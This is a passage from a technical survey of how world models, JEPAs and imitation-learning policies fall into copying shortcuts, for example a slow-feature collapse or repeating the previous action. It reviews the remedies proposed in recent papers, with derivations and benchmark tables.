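If the current and next screens have a similarity of 0.9, a loss that only compares the prediction with the next screen, 1 − ẑ·z⁺, is just 0.1 for a copy of the current screen. The contrastive loss is at least 1.64 for the copy, and 0.21 for a perfect prediction if the current screen is the only wrong answer. But with only that wrong answer, the network could satisfy the loss by predicting any other screen. Yu and colleagues therefore include up to 384 latents from other recent transitions as wrong answers. These also help separate actions with similar results, such as two sorting options in the same menu.

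On AndroidWorld, a set of 116 tasks in real phone apps, the agent's success rate rose in stages:

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Original agent | 27.68% |
| With a trained module for choosing among actions | 36.36% |
| With prediction of the next latent as well | 38.18% |
| With the contrastive loss | 40.18% |

Most of the gain came from learning to choose among the proposed actions, before the model predicted any screens. The contrastive loss added two percentage points, or two to three tasks, in a single run, so the evidence that it helps is weak.

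Yu and colleagues also report fewer identity shortcuts, but they measured their own model on latents and the other models on pixels, so the figures are not directly comparable. In a separate analysis, they removed what similar screens had in common, then looked for differences between the predicted results of clicks, scrolls and typing. The differences were clear in the part of the network that represents the correct action but did not appear in the part that the contrastive loss had trained to predict the next screen.

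### Retimed video pairs

A world model can also ignore its action input without copying any frame, if the first frame suggests a likely future. Li, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *World Models as Native Latent Action Models*, encountered this problem when they tried to extract actions from videos without action labels. They used one pretrained video model both to condense the motion in a clip into a short code, which they call a latent action, and to regenerate the clip from its first frame and this code.

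The model had already been trained on many videos of robots and hands at work, so it could predict a plausible continuation from the first frame alone. This often works in ordinary data, where each first frame comes with only one future. The code started out as random numbers that didn't help prediction, and the model learned to ignore it during training.

Li and colleagues removed this option by pairing every training clip with a second version made from the same recording, with the same first frame but different timing. The second version might stay frozen, pause halfway, change speed, or run backwards into earlier footage. They mixed both versions with the same noise at the same level.

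At full noise, the two mixtures are identical, and only the code distinguishes which version the model should generate. If the model ignores the code, it must produce the same output for both. The best such output is the midpoint between the two targets, which leaves a combined squared error of half the squared distance between the versions. At lower noise levels, the mixtures begin to show the motion, so the code matters less. Training on these pairs therefore penalizes ignoring the code most at full noise, where generation starts and where image-to-video models also rely most on the given image.

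In one example, the original clip showed a robot arm picking up a tissue, and its retimed version was frozen. After 2,000 training steps without pairs, the model generated a video of the arm moving towards a cup whichever clip's code it was given. After 2,000 steps with pairs, the frozen clip's code produced a still video, but the original clip's code still produced one of the arm moving to the cup. After 13,000 steps, both generated videos ended as their source clips did.

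This comparison consists of example frames without scores, and it does not show what 13,000 steps without pairs would have achieved. On LARY, a test of how much such codes reveal about the actions in a video, the finished model's average error in recovering robot movements was 0.25, compared with 0.37 for the best earlier method. But Li and colleagues did not repeat this test without the pairs, so it is unclear how much the pairs contributed.

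Retiming also yields a limited range of alternative futures, because it changes when and how fast the arm moves along a recorded path but never shows the arm reaching for a different object. Some retimed motion is also physically impossible. A robot arm can stop halfway through a movement, but a model trained on video of a cup pausing mid-fall would learn something false about gravity.

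## When the model also learns its own target

Redundant parts of a target leave the best predictor unchanged only while the target is fixed, but some networks learn their own target during training.

Joint-embedding prediction is the usual design for such networks. An encoder E turns each frame oₜ into a latent zₜ = E(oₜ), and a predictor P estimates the next latent from the current one and the action aₜ. The loss is

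L = ‖P(zₜ, aₜ) − zₜ₊₁‖², where zₜ₊₁ = E(oₜ₊₁).

Researchers call such a model a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It never has to reconstruct a frame, so it can leave out details that are impossible to predict, such as the flicker of leaves. But training adjusts both the predictor and the encoder that produces its target, so the loss can fall because the predictor improves or because the encoder stops recording whatever the predictor gets wrong.

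### How the moving part shrinks

Zhao, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of End-to-end Latent Representation Learning*, worked out what this means for copying. They write the next latent as a sum of three parts,

zₜ₊₁ = α_S·S + α·D + α_N·ε,

where S is static or changes slowly, D moves in response to the action, and ε is unpredictable noise. Each part has a mean square of 1, so the three α's determine how much of the latent each part takes up. Now suppose that there is no noise, that S stays constant throughout a video, and that the predictor returns the current latent. The static part cancels, and the loss is

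E‖zₜ₊₁ − zₜ‖² = α²·E‖Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ‖².

For the oscillator, the copy predictor's error depended only on the data and the sampling rate. Here the encoder also controls it through α. Suppose the latent has a total variance of 1. Before it is scaled by α, the moving part also has a variance of 1, and its correlation from one frame to the next is 0.5, so its mean squared change is 1. If the static and moving parts are equally large, α² is 0.5 and copying leaves half of the variance unexplained. If α² falls to 0.01 and the static part makes up the rest of the variance, copying has an R² of 0.99, although the scene moves as before. At α = 0 the copy is perfect. Zhao and colleagues call this the slow-feature shortcut.

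The formula doesn't prove that training will end there, because it assumes a copy predictor from the start. Let u be the predictor's error on the moving part divided by the copy predictor's, so that u is 1 for copying and 0 for a predictor that has learned the dynamics. The loss is then

α²·u·E‖Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ‖²,

which reaches zero if either α or u does. A network that learned the dynamics first would have no reason to shrink α. But dynamics are usually slow to learn, and a falling α makes them slower, because the gradient that improves the predictor is proportional to α². When α drops from 0.5 to 0.1, that gradient drops to a twenty-fifth.

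Zhao and colleagues, whose network divides each frame into small square patches, describe the shortcut both across patches and within them. In a typical recording of a robot, most patches show a table or a wall, and these dominate the average loss as still pixels do in video. In a patch where the robot's arm is moving, the latent can still record the arm's colour and rough outline while leaving out its pose, which changes faster.

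### Why rules against collapse allow this

A JEPA needs a safeguard against collapse, in which every frame gets the same latent. Some safeguards, including SIGReg, push the latents of a batch of scenes towards a Gaussian distribution with the same variance in every direction. Latents that record only the background can have this distribution if the backgrounds differ enough between scenes, and the model can predict them without error by copying them forward.

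Another safeguard is to produce the targets with a second encoder whose parameters are an exponential moving average (EMA) of the first encoder's. The average changes slowly, so the targets do too, but this does nothing to preserve motion in them. Zhao and colleagues argue that the EMA encoder still drifts towards static features because they give smaller errors. That argument is less rigorous than their formula, since no gradient flows through an EMA target. Training can lower α only indirectly, by changing the first encoder's parameters, which then feed into the average.

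Sobal and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features*, had already given a proof for VICReg, a safeguard that penalises latent dimensions that vary too little or correlate with each other. In the proof, every video has a background of Gaussian noise that stays the same from frame to frame. The encoder copies some of the noise values into the latent, and the predictor returns its input.

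- The prediction error is zero because the noise does not change during a video.
- The variance penalty is zero because the noise differs between videos, provided that it differs enough.
- The correlation penalty is zero because the noise values are independent.

The total loss is therefore zero, although the latent contains nothing about what moves.

Sobal and colleagues tested this on a million 17-frame sequences of a dot moving around a square. The action was the dot's displacement. The background was random noise or photographs, and it either changed every frame or stayed fixed for the whole sequence. After training, they used a linear readout to recover the dot's position from the latents.

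The JEPAs located the dot well when the background changed in every frame but failed when it was fixed, even though the researchers tuned the settings separately for each type and brightness of background. A model trained to reconstruct the frames located the dot against both kinds of background, up to a noise brightness of 1.5 times the dot's. Adding a second, stationary dot in place of the noise also made the JEPAs worse. A perfectly predictable distraction thus harmed the JEPAs more than an unpredictable one, which the encoder could ignore to reduce its loss.

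*H-JEPA* (2026) points out three limits of the proof. The proof shows that a useless encoder can reach zero loss but not that training prefers one, it assumes a copy predictor, and it covers only Gaussian noise. The first two limits also apply to the formula with α. *H-JEPA* also gives a more general argument that assumes no particular form of encoder or predictor. Measuring latents while a network learns makes it easier to see whether training moves toward a useless encoder.

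### Measurements on a robot model

Zhao and colleagues did this with a world-action model, which predicts future latents and also chooses a robot's actions. They trained a network of about 110 million parameters on 245 hours of robot recordings, then on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. They also tested it, without further training, on LIBERO-Plus, which alters things such as the tasks' backgrounds, lighting, camera positions or object layouts.

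Ordinary collapse was easy to prevent. Without a safeguard, the latents had an effective rank of 1.03, so they varied in essentially one direction. With EMA, the effective rank rose to 76.8 and success on LIBERO-Plus rose from 2.18% to 30.43%. SIGReg gave the same effective rank but lower success rates than EMA, so effective rank was a poor predictor of how useful the latents were.

To look for the shortcut, the researchers followed each patch through clips of 16 frames and calculated

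R = (average variance over time within a patch) / (total variance over all patches and times).

In the model with EMA, R fell quickly during training. Images decoded from the predicted latents suggest that the encoder was losing information, because the robot's gripper faded into a blur as fine-tuning went on. Since R is a share, it would also have fallen if the encoder had only added static detail. The loss was far from complete, as a linear readout from the encoder's latents still recovered the velocity of the robot's hand with an R² of 0.887 on LIBERO and 0.756 on LIBERO-Plus.

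Zhao and colleagues also compared four visual objectives, each trained alongside action prediction. The last column gives the R² of a linear readout of the gripper's joint position.

| Visual objective | Success on LIBERO | Success on LIBERO-Plus | Gripper readout on LIBERO-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.95% | 2.09% | 0.264 |
| Match different crops of the same clip | 80.20% | 11.00% | 0.591 |
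| Predict masked latents | 93.60% | 24.81% | 0.840 |
| Predict the next latent | 93.25% | 26.65% | 0.805 |
| Predict four future latents from the current one | 95.85% | 27.20% | 0.876 |

The success rates for next-latent prediction come from the preceding stage of the study, which already used that objective. Next-latent prediction uses teacher forcing, which makes copying easier than when all four predictions start from the current latent, but the difference in success was small, about half a point on LIBERO-Plus. Matching crops was the weakest of the four objectives. It trains an encoder to give the same output for different views of a scene, which is useful for recognising objects but does not directly train the encoder to record how they move.

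The 30.43% baseline used a flow-matching version of the last objective, in which the predictor also receives the future latents mixed with noise. Strong noise was important, as it was for image-to-video models. With the weakest noise tested, success was only 22.26%, possibly because more of the future latents remained visible in the input.

### Two remedies

The first remedy gives more weight to changes over time. Let e₁ to e₄ be the errors in the four predicted latents, and ē their average. The ordinary squared error splits into two terms,

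Σ‖eₖ‖² = 4‖ē‖² + Σ‖eₖ − ē‖².

The first term is the error in the average latent over the four frames, and the second is the error in how the latent changes across those frames. Zhao and colleagues doubled the weight of the second term, which they calculate with a frequency transform. This raised the success rate on LIBERO-Plus from 30.43% to 35.50%.

Equal weights in the same formula gave 29.86%, so the gain came from the weighting. Success fell to 32.97% at three to one and 28.00% at four to one. The researchers chose two to one by comparing success on the same benchmarks, so its 35.50% may be somewhat optimistic.

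Changing the weights also does not remove the incentive. For a copy predictor, both terms are proportional to α², so the loss still reaches zero when the moving part disappears. This is consistent with the measurements, in which the remedy slowed the fall in R.

The second remedy removes nearly static patches from the loss. For each patch, Zhao and colleagues calculate what fraction of the latent's squared length comes from variation over time. They drop patches where that fraction is 2% or less, up to 30% of the patches in each camera view. With both remedies, success on LIBERO-Plus was 36.90%. One weakness is that the calculation uses the learned latents, so if the encoder has already stopped recording an object's motion, the patch containing it will look static too.

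The readouts improved along with the success rates. On LIBERO-Plus, the R² for reading the velocity of the robot's hand from the predicted latents rose from 0.543 to 0.591. The first remedy helped most when the test changed something static, such as the background or lighting, as we would expect if the latents had come to depend less on such features.

Starting from an encoder trained on video raised success from 36.90% to 46.55%, a larger gain than both remedies gave together. Zhao and colleagues started the same way with a 1.6-billion-parameter model, trained it on about 6,400 hours of recordings, and reached 84.46%. This model also outperformed versions with frozen encoders, whose targets could not drift. Learning the target can evidently be worth the risk, although this comparison does not show how much the remedies contributed at that size.

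### Adding a task that needs both frames

In *MotionJEPA*, Karmann, Li and colleagues (2026) observed the shortcut in simple video games. In their version of Pong, a ball moves quickly, the agent controls two bats, and a score changes slowly. After training each model, they tested how well a separate network could recover these features from the model's latents. An error of 0 means perfect recovery, and an error of 1 is no better than guessing the average.

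| Model | Ball | Bats | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained encoder | 0.143 | 0.093 | 0.115 |
| LeWorldModel, a JEPA with SIGReg | 0.999 | 1.002 | 0.003 |
| LeWorldModel, tuned for this game | 0.163 | 0.018 | 0.012 |
| JEPA trained to reveal the action | 1.001 | 0.002 | 1.002 |
| MotionJEPA | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.004 |

The untrained encoder preserved most of the information about the ball, and training LeWorldModel removed it. In another game, where a dinosaur jumps over cactuses, the error for the dinosaur fell to about 0.1 after 5,000 training steps and then rose to 1.0 by step 20,000. The model had learned to encode the dinosaur and then stopped encoding it, but the training loss showed no sign of a problem. Tuning largely solved the problem in Pong but helped much less in the other two games.

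MotionJEPA predicts the next latent from past latents and actions, like an ordinary JEPA, and adds a second task during training:

target: dₜ = F(oₜ₊₁ − oₜ), prediction: G(zₜ, zₜ₊₁).

F is another encoder that takes the difference between two images as input. G is a small network that receives the latents of both frames, so it does not have to forecast anything. The target is therefore redundant by design, but it is still useful for training the encoder. A fixed background disappears in the subtraction, so G can predict dₜ only if the latents still contain information about what moved. SIGReg keeps dₜ from collapsing. If α fell to zero, zₜ and zₜ₊₁ would be identical and G could not recover what had changed, so shrinking the moving part now increases G's prediction error.

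Karmann and colleagues then tested planning in four simulated environments with a fixed wood-texture background. Over 25 steps, LeWorldModel succeeded in 20.4% of trials on average and MotionJEPA in 81.8%. These tests did not include flickering backgrounds. Flicker would appear in the difference image, so the extra task might lead the encoder to keep noise that an ordinary JEPA learns to discard.

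Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-JEPA*, use the difference between latents as an input. A decoder A receives this difference and has to recover the action:

target: aₜ, prediction: A(zₜ₊₁ − zₜ).

In practice, the decoder receives the difference across five steps and recovers all five actions. The forward predictor still receives zₜ and aₜ and predicts zₜ₊₁, not the change. MotionJEPA's target comes from a difference between images, and Delta-JEPA's extra target is the action, so neither has a target that is a difference between latents the predictor already receives.

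If consecutive latents become identical, the decoder cannot recover the action from them. Without the action loss, Delta-JEPA nearly collapsed and hardly ever planned successfully. Giving the decoder both latents instead of their difference reduced success from 89.07% to 76.47% on Push-T, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block. On the other three tasks, success fell by 0.7 to 4.1 percentage points.

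The action loss protects only features that help reveal the action. On Push-T, a linear readout located the agent more accurately from Delta-JEPA's latents than from LeWorldModel's (squared error of 0.004 versus 0.017), but it located the block less accurately (0.189 versus 0.041). The model in the Pong table that lost the ball and the score also relied on recovering actions. The two extra tasks can complement each other. In the wood texture tests, Karmann and colleagues measured 77.2% success with their own version of the action loss and 86.4% when they combined it with MotionJEPA.

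A latent can keep every moving object and still lack its velocity. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frozen in a Frame* that one sharp image shows where things are but not how fast they are moving. Two pendulums at the same angle that swing in opposite directions look the same, so any encoder that sees only one frame gives them the same latent. A predictor that receives several past frames can estimate the velocity, but its target still doesn't contain it.

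Their model, TI-JEPA, therefore adds a motion code vₜ to the single-frame latent qₜ. It calculates vₜ from two differences, qₜ₋₁ − qₜ₋₂ and qₜ − qₜ₋₁. The predictor takes qₜ, vₜ and the action, and outputs both qₜ₊₁ and vₜ₊₁. This target overlaps with the input, because vₜ₊₁ depends on qₜ − qₜ₋₁ as well as on the new difference, qₜ₊₁ − qₜ. How much of the target the predictor can compute without learning the dynamics depends on how well vₜ preserves the shared difference. TI-JEPA still did better than a baseline with the same memory when it had to stop at a goal. It finished 55% closer to the goal with a pendulum and 64% closer with a pole balanced on a cart.

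### Null results

Extra objectives do not reliably help. Adhikari (2026), in *Factorized Latent Dynamics for Video JEPA*, tried 18 variants of a JEPA that predicts the latents of masked parts of a video. Several of them use differences between latents as targets, and in two this is the only addition. One of the two is also called Delta-JEPA, but it is a different method from Zhang and colleagues' and has the loss

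‖(zₜ₊₁ − zₜ) − (hₜ₊₁ − hₜ)‖₁,

where z comes from the encoder in training and h from its EMA copy. The encoder in training has already processed both frames, so matching the difference requires no forecast.

The other, LD-JEPA, predicts hₜ₊₁ − hₜ from zₜ alone. In Adhikari's pseudocode, the encoder processes the whole clip, without masking, before the prediction. A video transformer normally lets each part of a clip influence every other part, so zₜ may already contain information about the next frame, in which case the model isn't strictly forecasting.

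The table gives classification accuracy for types of dive (Diving-48), actions with objects (Something-Something) and objects in photographs (ImageNet-100).

| Objective | Diving-48 | Something-Something | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 8.68% | 8.39% | 24.86% |
| Adhikari's Delta-JEPA | 7.41% | 3.80% | 16.76% |
| LD-JEPA | 6.95% | 13.41% | 22.80% |
| Weighted temporal frequencies | 5.69% | 3.37% | 12.62% |
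| LD-JEPA with separate channels and error weighting | 8.38% | 11.60% | 30.78% |

Of the 14 variants trained on this mixture of data, only LD-JEPA and the extended version in the last row improved accuracy on Something-Something. The extended version keeps appearance and motion in separate channels and gives more weight to the largest errors. Ten of the 14 lost more than five points on ImageNet-100. The objective that weighted temporal frequencies resembles Zhao and colleagues' first remedy, but it reduced accuracy on all three tests. These results come from single training runs of small models with low accuracy, so they are weak evidence against any particular method. But they give little reason to expect a loss on temporal changes to help in general.

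Adhikari also tested a penalty on ‖hₜ₊₁ − hₜ‖₁, the copy predictor's absolute rather than squared error. This penalty directly rewards the slow-feature shortcut, so it should make the latents worse for motion and better for appearance. As expected, accuracy fell from 8.38% to 5.58% on Diving-48 and rose from 12.02% to 13.64% on ImageNet-100. However, accuracy also rose from 27.5% to 67.5% on an artificial task of recognising simple movements, which the shortcut does not explain.

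### Unpredictable features that survive

The formula with α treats the moving part in isolation, but features of a scene often help to predict one another. *Predictive Closure* (Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg, 2026) gives the example of a traffic light. Its next colour may be impossible to predict, which is a reason for the encoder to drop colour. But the current colour shows whether a waiting cyclist is about to ride, so dropping it makes the cyclist harder to predict.

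Levy and colleagues prove that an ideally trained JEPA chooses features as a set. Let Yₜ(S) be the current values of the features in a set S. Among the sets that exactly fill the latent's capacity, the model represents the one with the largest

I(Yₜ(S); Yₜ₊₁(S)),

which is the mutual information between the set's current and next values, or how many bits of uncertainty about the next values the current ones remove. An unpredictable feature can belong to the best set if it reveals enough about the others.

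To test this, they trained JEPAs on pictures containing two small images and a light that was randomly red or green. At every step, a new image replaced one of the two. With probability q the light determined which, and otherwise the choice was random. If the latent represents both images, including the light adds

1 − H((1 + q)/2) bits,

where H is the entropy of a two-way choice with that probability. This is 0 at q = 0, 0.19 at q = 0.5 and 1 at q = 1. At q = 1 the light is worth as much as a perfectly predictable feature of the same size, although its own next colour remains random. As q increased, a separate network could recover the light's colour from the latents more accurately, as the theory predicts.

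Features can also displace unrelated features. In another experiment, the pictures contained two pairs of images, and within each pair one image could be copied into the other's position in the next frame. When Levy and colleagues made copying more reliable in only one pair, the latents represented that pair better and the other pair worse, although the other pair had not changed.

These experiments used latents of only three numbers, and the proof assumes that prediction errors are Gaussian and that the latents match their prescribed distribution exactly. The direction of the effect still matters for robots because an arm's position helps to predict the motion of the cup it is pushing. Training a JEPA therefore favors keeping the arm in the latents more than the arm's speed alone would suggest.

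The theory also shows why the model need not favor slow features. In Sobal and colleagues' experiment, the dot's position and the action together determine its next position exactly, so an ideal predictor would have no error on either the dot or the fixed noise. The trained JEPAs still failed to encode the dot, probably because they learned to copy the noise first. Copying works from the start, whereas predicting the dot requires the network to learn how the action moves it.

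## Copying the previous action in imitation learning

In imitation learning, the target is an action. Engineers record an expert, such as a human driver, and train a network to do what the expert did. The simplest method is behavioural cloning, in which the network, or policy, receives recent observations o and predicts the expert's action a. With squared error the loss is

L = E‖π(oₜ, oₜ₋₁, …, oₜ₋ₖ) − aₜ‖²,

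where π is the policy and k is the number of past observations it receives.

Researchers have reported since the mid-2000s that policies given past frames often drive worse than policies that see only the current one, even though a single camera image does not show how fast the other cars are moving. In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) point out that the policies with past frames predict the expert's actions better on new recordings, which rules out overfitting. They call the failure the copycat problem.

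### A car at a red light

If the driver in the earlier red-light example either brakes or accelerates, and repeats the previous action on 95% of the recorded steps, a policy that always repeats the previous action is 95% accurate. In a test on recordings, the previous action is always the driver's, so the policy makes one mistake when the light turns green and is right again a step later. On the road, the policy repeats its own previous action, so once it has braked for a red light, it never starts moving again.

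Copying scores even better at a higher frame rate, as it did for the oscillator. With twice as many steps and the same number of changes, the copying policy is 97.5% accurate.

A policy that read the traffic light perfectly would be 100% accurate, so copying is not the best solution. A policy that misread 6% of the images at random would be 94% accurate, and its skill score relative to copying, which has a 5% error rate, would be 1 − 0.06/0.05 = −0.2. Yet it would start driving almost as soon as the light changed. A skill score calculated on recorded actions can therefore rank a policy that responds to the light lower than a copying policy that never moves.

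Wen and colleagues expect a policy to copy the previous action when the expert's actions are strongly correlated over time and the policy can easily recover past actions from its observations. Withholding the previous action is not enough to prevent this, because two consecutive frames show whether the car moved, and so roughly what the driver was doing.

They tested this on six simulated robots, giving each policy the joint positions from the last two frames but not the velocities. After training, they let the policies act and measured how well a small network could predict each action from the previous nine. The policies' actions were more predictable than the expert's for all six robots. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, the prediction error was 0.0011 for the policy and 0.0086 for the expert. A two-legged robot fell because its right knee kept repeating the same action, and some instances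 of HalfCheetah, a running robot, never started to move.

Predictable actions do not prove that a policy is copying, since a robot that is stuck for another reason also repeats its actions. However, the policies whose actions had become most predictable tended to earn the least reward relative to the expert.

### Removing the previous action

Wen and colleagues tried to remove information about the previous action from the policy's internal representation. An encoder E turns the observations into a vector e, and a decoder F predicts the next action from e. A third network, the adversary D, is trained to predict the previous action from e, while E is trained to make that prediction less accurate.

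Removing everything about the previous action would go too far, because it is usually almost the same as the next one. D therefore also receives the correct next action. D then already has whatever the two actions share, so the encoder gains nothing by removing it. The full objective is

min over E and F, max over D: ‖F(e) − aₜ‖² + λ·K − α·‖D(μ, aₜ) − aₜ₋₁‖²,

where e is a noisy version of the vector μ, and K is a penalty on the amount of information that e carries. The constants λ and α set the weight of the penalty and of the adversary. The table gives the average reward.

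| Robot | One frame | Two frames | Two frames, with adversary and penalty | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1300 | 1750 | 2150 | 2348 |
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 1086 | 1780 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 671 | 4963 |
| Reacher | −79 | −64 | −54 | −10 |
| Walker2d | 363 | 592 | 1296 | 2428 |
| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 1250 | 1336 |

The second frame helped for five of the six robots even without the adversary, so the copycat problem can limit the benefit of past observations without making them harmful. The adversary accounted for only part of the further gain, since training with the information penalty alone reached 1260 on HalfCheetah.

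The Hopper results also show that training loss can be misleading. The policy trained with the adversary but no penalty had about ten times the error of ordinary cloning in predicting the expert's next action, but it earned more than twice the reward (683 compared with 293).

### Giving more weight to changes

The adversary did not work nearly as well when the observations were images. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*, therefore changed the loss instead of the network. They argue that training will prefer copying whenever the expert changes its action so rarely that copying has a lower error than the best policy the network can realistically learn. In the traffic-light example, copying has an error of 5% and the imperfect light reader 6%. The method makes the rare changes count for more:

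1. Train a small network to predict each action from the expert's previous actions alone.
2. Calculate its squared error at every step of the recordings.
3. Give more weight to the steps with large errors, for example a fixed weight W above some threshold and a weight of 1 elsewhere.
4. Train the policy on the weighted loss.

If each change of action has a weight of 5, the copying policy's weighted error rises from 5% to about 21%. The error of the policy that reads the light stays at 6% if it misreads the light equally often at all times.

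With a very large weight W, the policy sometimes failed even to stay in its lane, because ordinary driving hardly counted in training. Errors in the recorded actions could also cause problems, since a wrong label looks like an unexpected change and gets a high weight. Wen and colleagues did not encounter this in their experiments.

### Predicting the change in a separate stream

*Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (Chuang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) splits the network into two streams. The memory stream receives the current and past frames and learns to predict the change in action, rₜ = aₜ − aₜ₋₁. The policy stream receives the current frame and an internal vector m from the memory stream, and predicts the action itself. The policy's loss does not update the memory stream, so it cannot train that stream to supply the previous action.

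The reason for predicting the change comes from information theory. The vector m should reveal as much as possible about the next action beyond what the previous action already reveals. This quantity is the conditional mutual information I(m; aₜ | aₜ₋₁). For anyone who knows the previous action, learning the next action is the same as learning the change, so

I(m; aₜ | aₜ₋₁) = H(rₜ | aₜ₋₁) − H(rₜ | m, aₜ₋₁) ≥ H(rₜ | aₜ₋₁) − H(rₜ | m),

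where H measures uncertainty. The inequality holds because knowing less can only leave more uncertainty. The first term on the right depends only on the data, so training the memory stream to predict rₜ from m raises the lower bound. It does not guarantee that m contains nothing about the previous action.

Both driving studies used CARLA, a driving simulator with a scripted expert, and tested on its dense-traffic routes. The table gives the percentage of routes completed. DAgger is an older method in which the expert supplies the correct action for situations the policy reaches. The other methods cannot query the expert this way.

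| Method | 2021 study, speed given | 2021 study, speed withheld | 2022 study, speed withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| One frame | 42.7 | 9.2 | 13.1 |
| Seven frames | 33.0 | 25.7 | 34.1 |
| Seven frames, adversary | 35.7 | 27.4 | 31.2 |
| Seven frames, weighted changes | 43.4 | 36.8 | 41.9 |
| Two streams | not tested | not tested | 52.0 |
| DAgger | 35.2 | 28.3 | 42.7 |

Past frames made driving worse only when the policy also received the car's speed. Speed was probably most of what the policy needed to know about the past, so the extra frames added little except a way to copy the previous action. With speed as an input, seven frames were no better than one, even when training gave more weight to changes in the action.

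In an ablation, Chuang and colleagues trained the memory stream to predict the previous action instead of the change in action. The previous action is the information they wanted to remove, yet the policy still completed 47.0% of routes, compared with 34.1% for ordinary cloning. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from separating the streams. The memory stream alone failed on every route.

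They also tested for copying directly by replacing all the past frames with the current one, which makes a moving car look stationary. They used only cases where the car was moving and the policy had chosen to keep driving. With the false history, ordinary cloning switched to stopping in 40.88% of cases, compared with 22.96% for weighted changes and 16.18% for the two-stream network. This is stronger evidence of copying than predictable actions are, because the current scene stays the same.

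### New goals for recorded traffic

These three methods date from 2020 to 2022, and later driving planners are larger and more varied. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (Zhou, Shi and Li, 2025) introduces a test for these later planners called Causality9k, built from Waymo's recordings of real traffic. In ordinary recordings, the first second of movement often reveals where the car will go. The researchers kept that second unchanged and added other destinations that the car could have reached by turning, changing lanes or going straight. They searched the road map for these destinations, excluding unrealistic routes such as those that cross two lanes at once, and expanded 3,888 scenarios to about 9,096.

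Zhou and colleagues tested MTR, a planner trained by imitation that proposes six possible paths. In simulation, it reached the destination in 51% of the original scenarios but only 21% of the new set. This drop is poor evidence of copying because the planner followed its most probable path without being given the new destination, so even a perfect driver would often have gone the wrong way. When they instead selected the proposed path closest to the destination, the success rate on the new set was 31%. This is a fairer test, but they did not report the same selection on the original scenarios, and some of the new manoeuvres may be harder.

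They then combined MTR with reinforcement learning, which trains a network through trial and error to maximise a reward. This planner received the destination as an input and succeeded in 58% of the original scenarios and 50% of the new set. It was also more dangerous than the imitation planner, with collisions in the new set rising from 16% to 22% of scenarios and cars ending off the road in 27%, up from 9%. The share of scenarios in which the car got stuck fell from 45% to 1%, but many of the cars that no longer got stuck crashed or left the road instead.

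### Planning without cameras

A planner can also score well on recorded drives without seeing the road. Many researchers test planners on nuScenes, a set of 1,000 recorded driving scenes. The planner proposes a path for the next three seconds, and the researchers measure its distance from the path the human driver took. This is called open-loop evaluation because the proposed path never affects the car.

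In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) trained a small network on 21 numbers: the car's last four positions and headings, its velocity and acceleration, and a command to turn or go straight. The network received no images. Its average error was 0.29 metres, about 20% lower than the 0.37 metres of VAD-Base, the best camera-based planner in the comparison.

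The command reveals a little of the answer, because researchers derive it from where the driver actually went. But VAD-Base also received a command, and without one the small network's error was still only 0.35 metres. VAD-Base had fewer collisions, 0.14% compared with 0.19%, a difference of two or three cases out of 4,819. Zhai and colleagues call their network an "impractical toy" and present it only as evidence against the test.

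Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, traced the result partly to the data, since 73.9% of nuScenes is driving straight ahead. They repeated the experiment without the past positions, which come from the human driver, not the planner. They also measured how often the planned path hits the edge of the road.

| Planner | Average error | Collisions with objects | Collisions with road edge |
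|---|---|---|---|
| Continue straight at current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Small network without cameras | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| VAD-Base, with cameras and speed | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| UniAD, with cameras and speed | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |

UniAD has a larger average error than the small network but hits the road edge about half as often, so the cameras do provide useful information that the average error doesn't reflect. But a version of VAD-Base relied far more on the car's own motion than on the road. When Li and colleagues gave it blank images, it could no longer detect objects, but its plans hardly got worse. When they set its speed input to 100 metres per second, its plans became absurd.

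Recorded drives are still useful. Li and colleagues note that they contain realistic camera images and the behaviour of other drivers, both of which simulators have difficulty reproducing. They also include complex traffic that would be hard to simulate. On this view, researchers should keep using recorded drives but choose more varied ones and measure more than the distance from the driver's path. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) gives this position some support. Its planner was more accurate than VAD on nuScenes and drove better in CARLA, so the recorded test and the simulator gave the same ranking in at least one comparison.

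Better recordings cannot reveal every copying failure, because the recorded car always goes where the human driver took it. More traffic lights in the data would increase the penalty for copying, but only a test in which the car follows the model's plan can show that it stays stopped at a green light.

### Policies that use too little of the past

Diffusion policies, a newer type, can have the opposite problem, because their actions are too hard to predict from their earlier ones. A diffusion policy generates a short sequence of actions by removing noise, much as a diffusion model generates video. *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (Torne, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared how predictable a policy's actions and an expert's actions are from their earlier ones. Policies trained to output actions directly, which the paper calls regression policies, were more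 predictable than the expert, as in the copycat problem. Diffusion policies given the same 16 past frames were 10 to 100 times less predictable than the expert.

Their solution, past-token prediction, makes the target more redundant. The policy has to output the actions it has already taken as well as those to come:

(âₜ₋ₖ, …, âₜ, …, âₜ₊ₕ) = π(oₜ₋ₖ, …, oₜ),

where h is the number of future steps. The table gives success rates on six simulated tasks. In the last two, the robot has to remember something from earlier, such as where it picked up a block.

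| Task | Diffusion, short history | Diffusion, 16 frames | Diffusion, 16 frames and past targets | Regression, 16 frames | Regression, 16 frames and past targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 67% | 59% | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Square | 79% | 17% | 89% | 78% | 74% |
| Tool hang | 51% | 0% | 75% | 40% | 41% |
| Transport | 60% | 0% | 67% | 51% | 63% |
| Long ALOHA | 28% | 20% | 98% | 100% | 99% |
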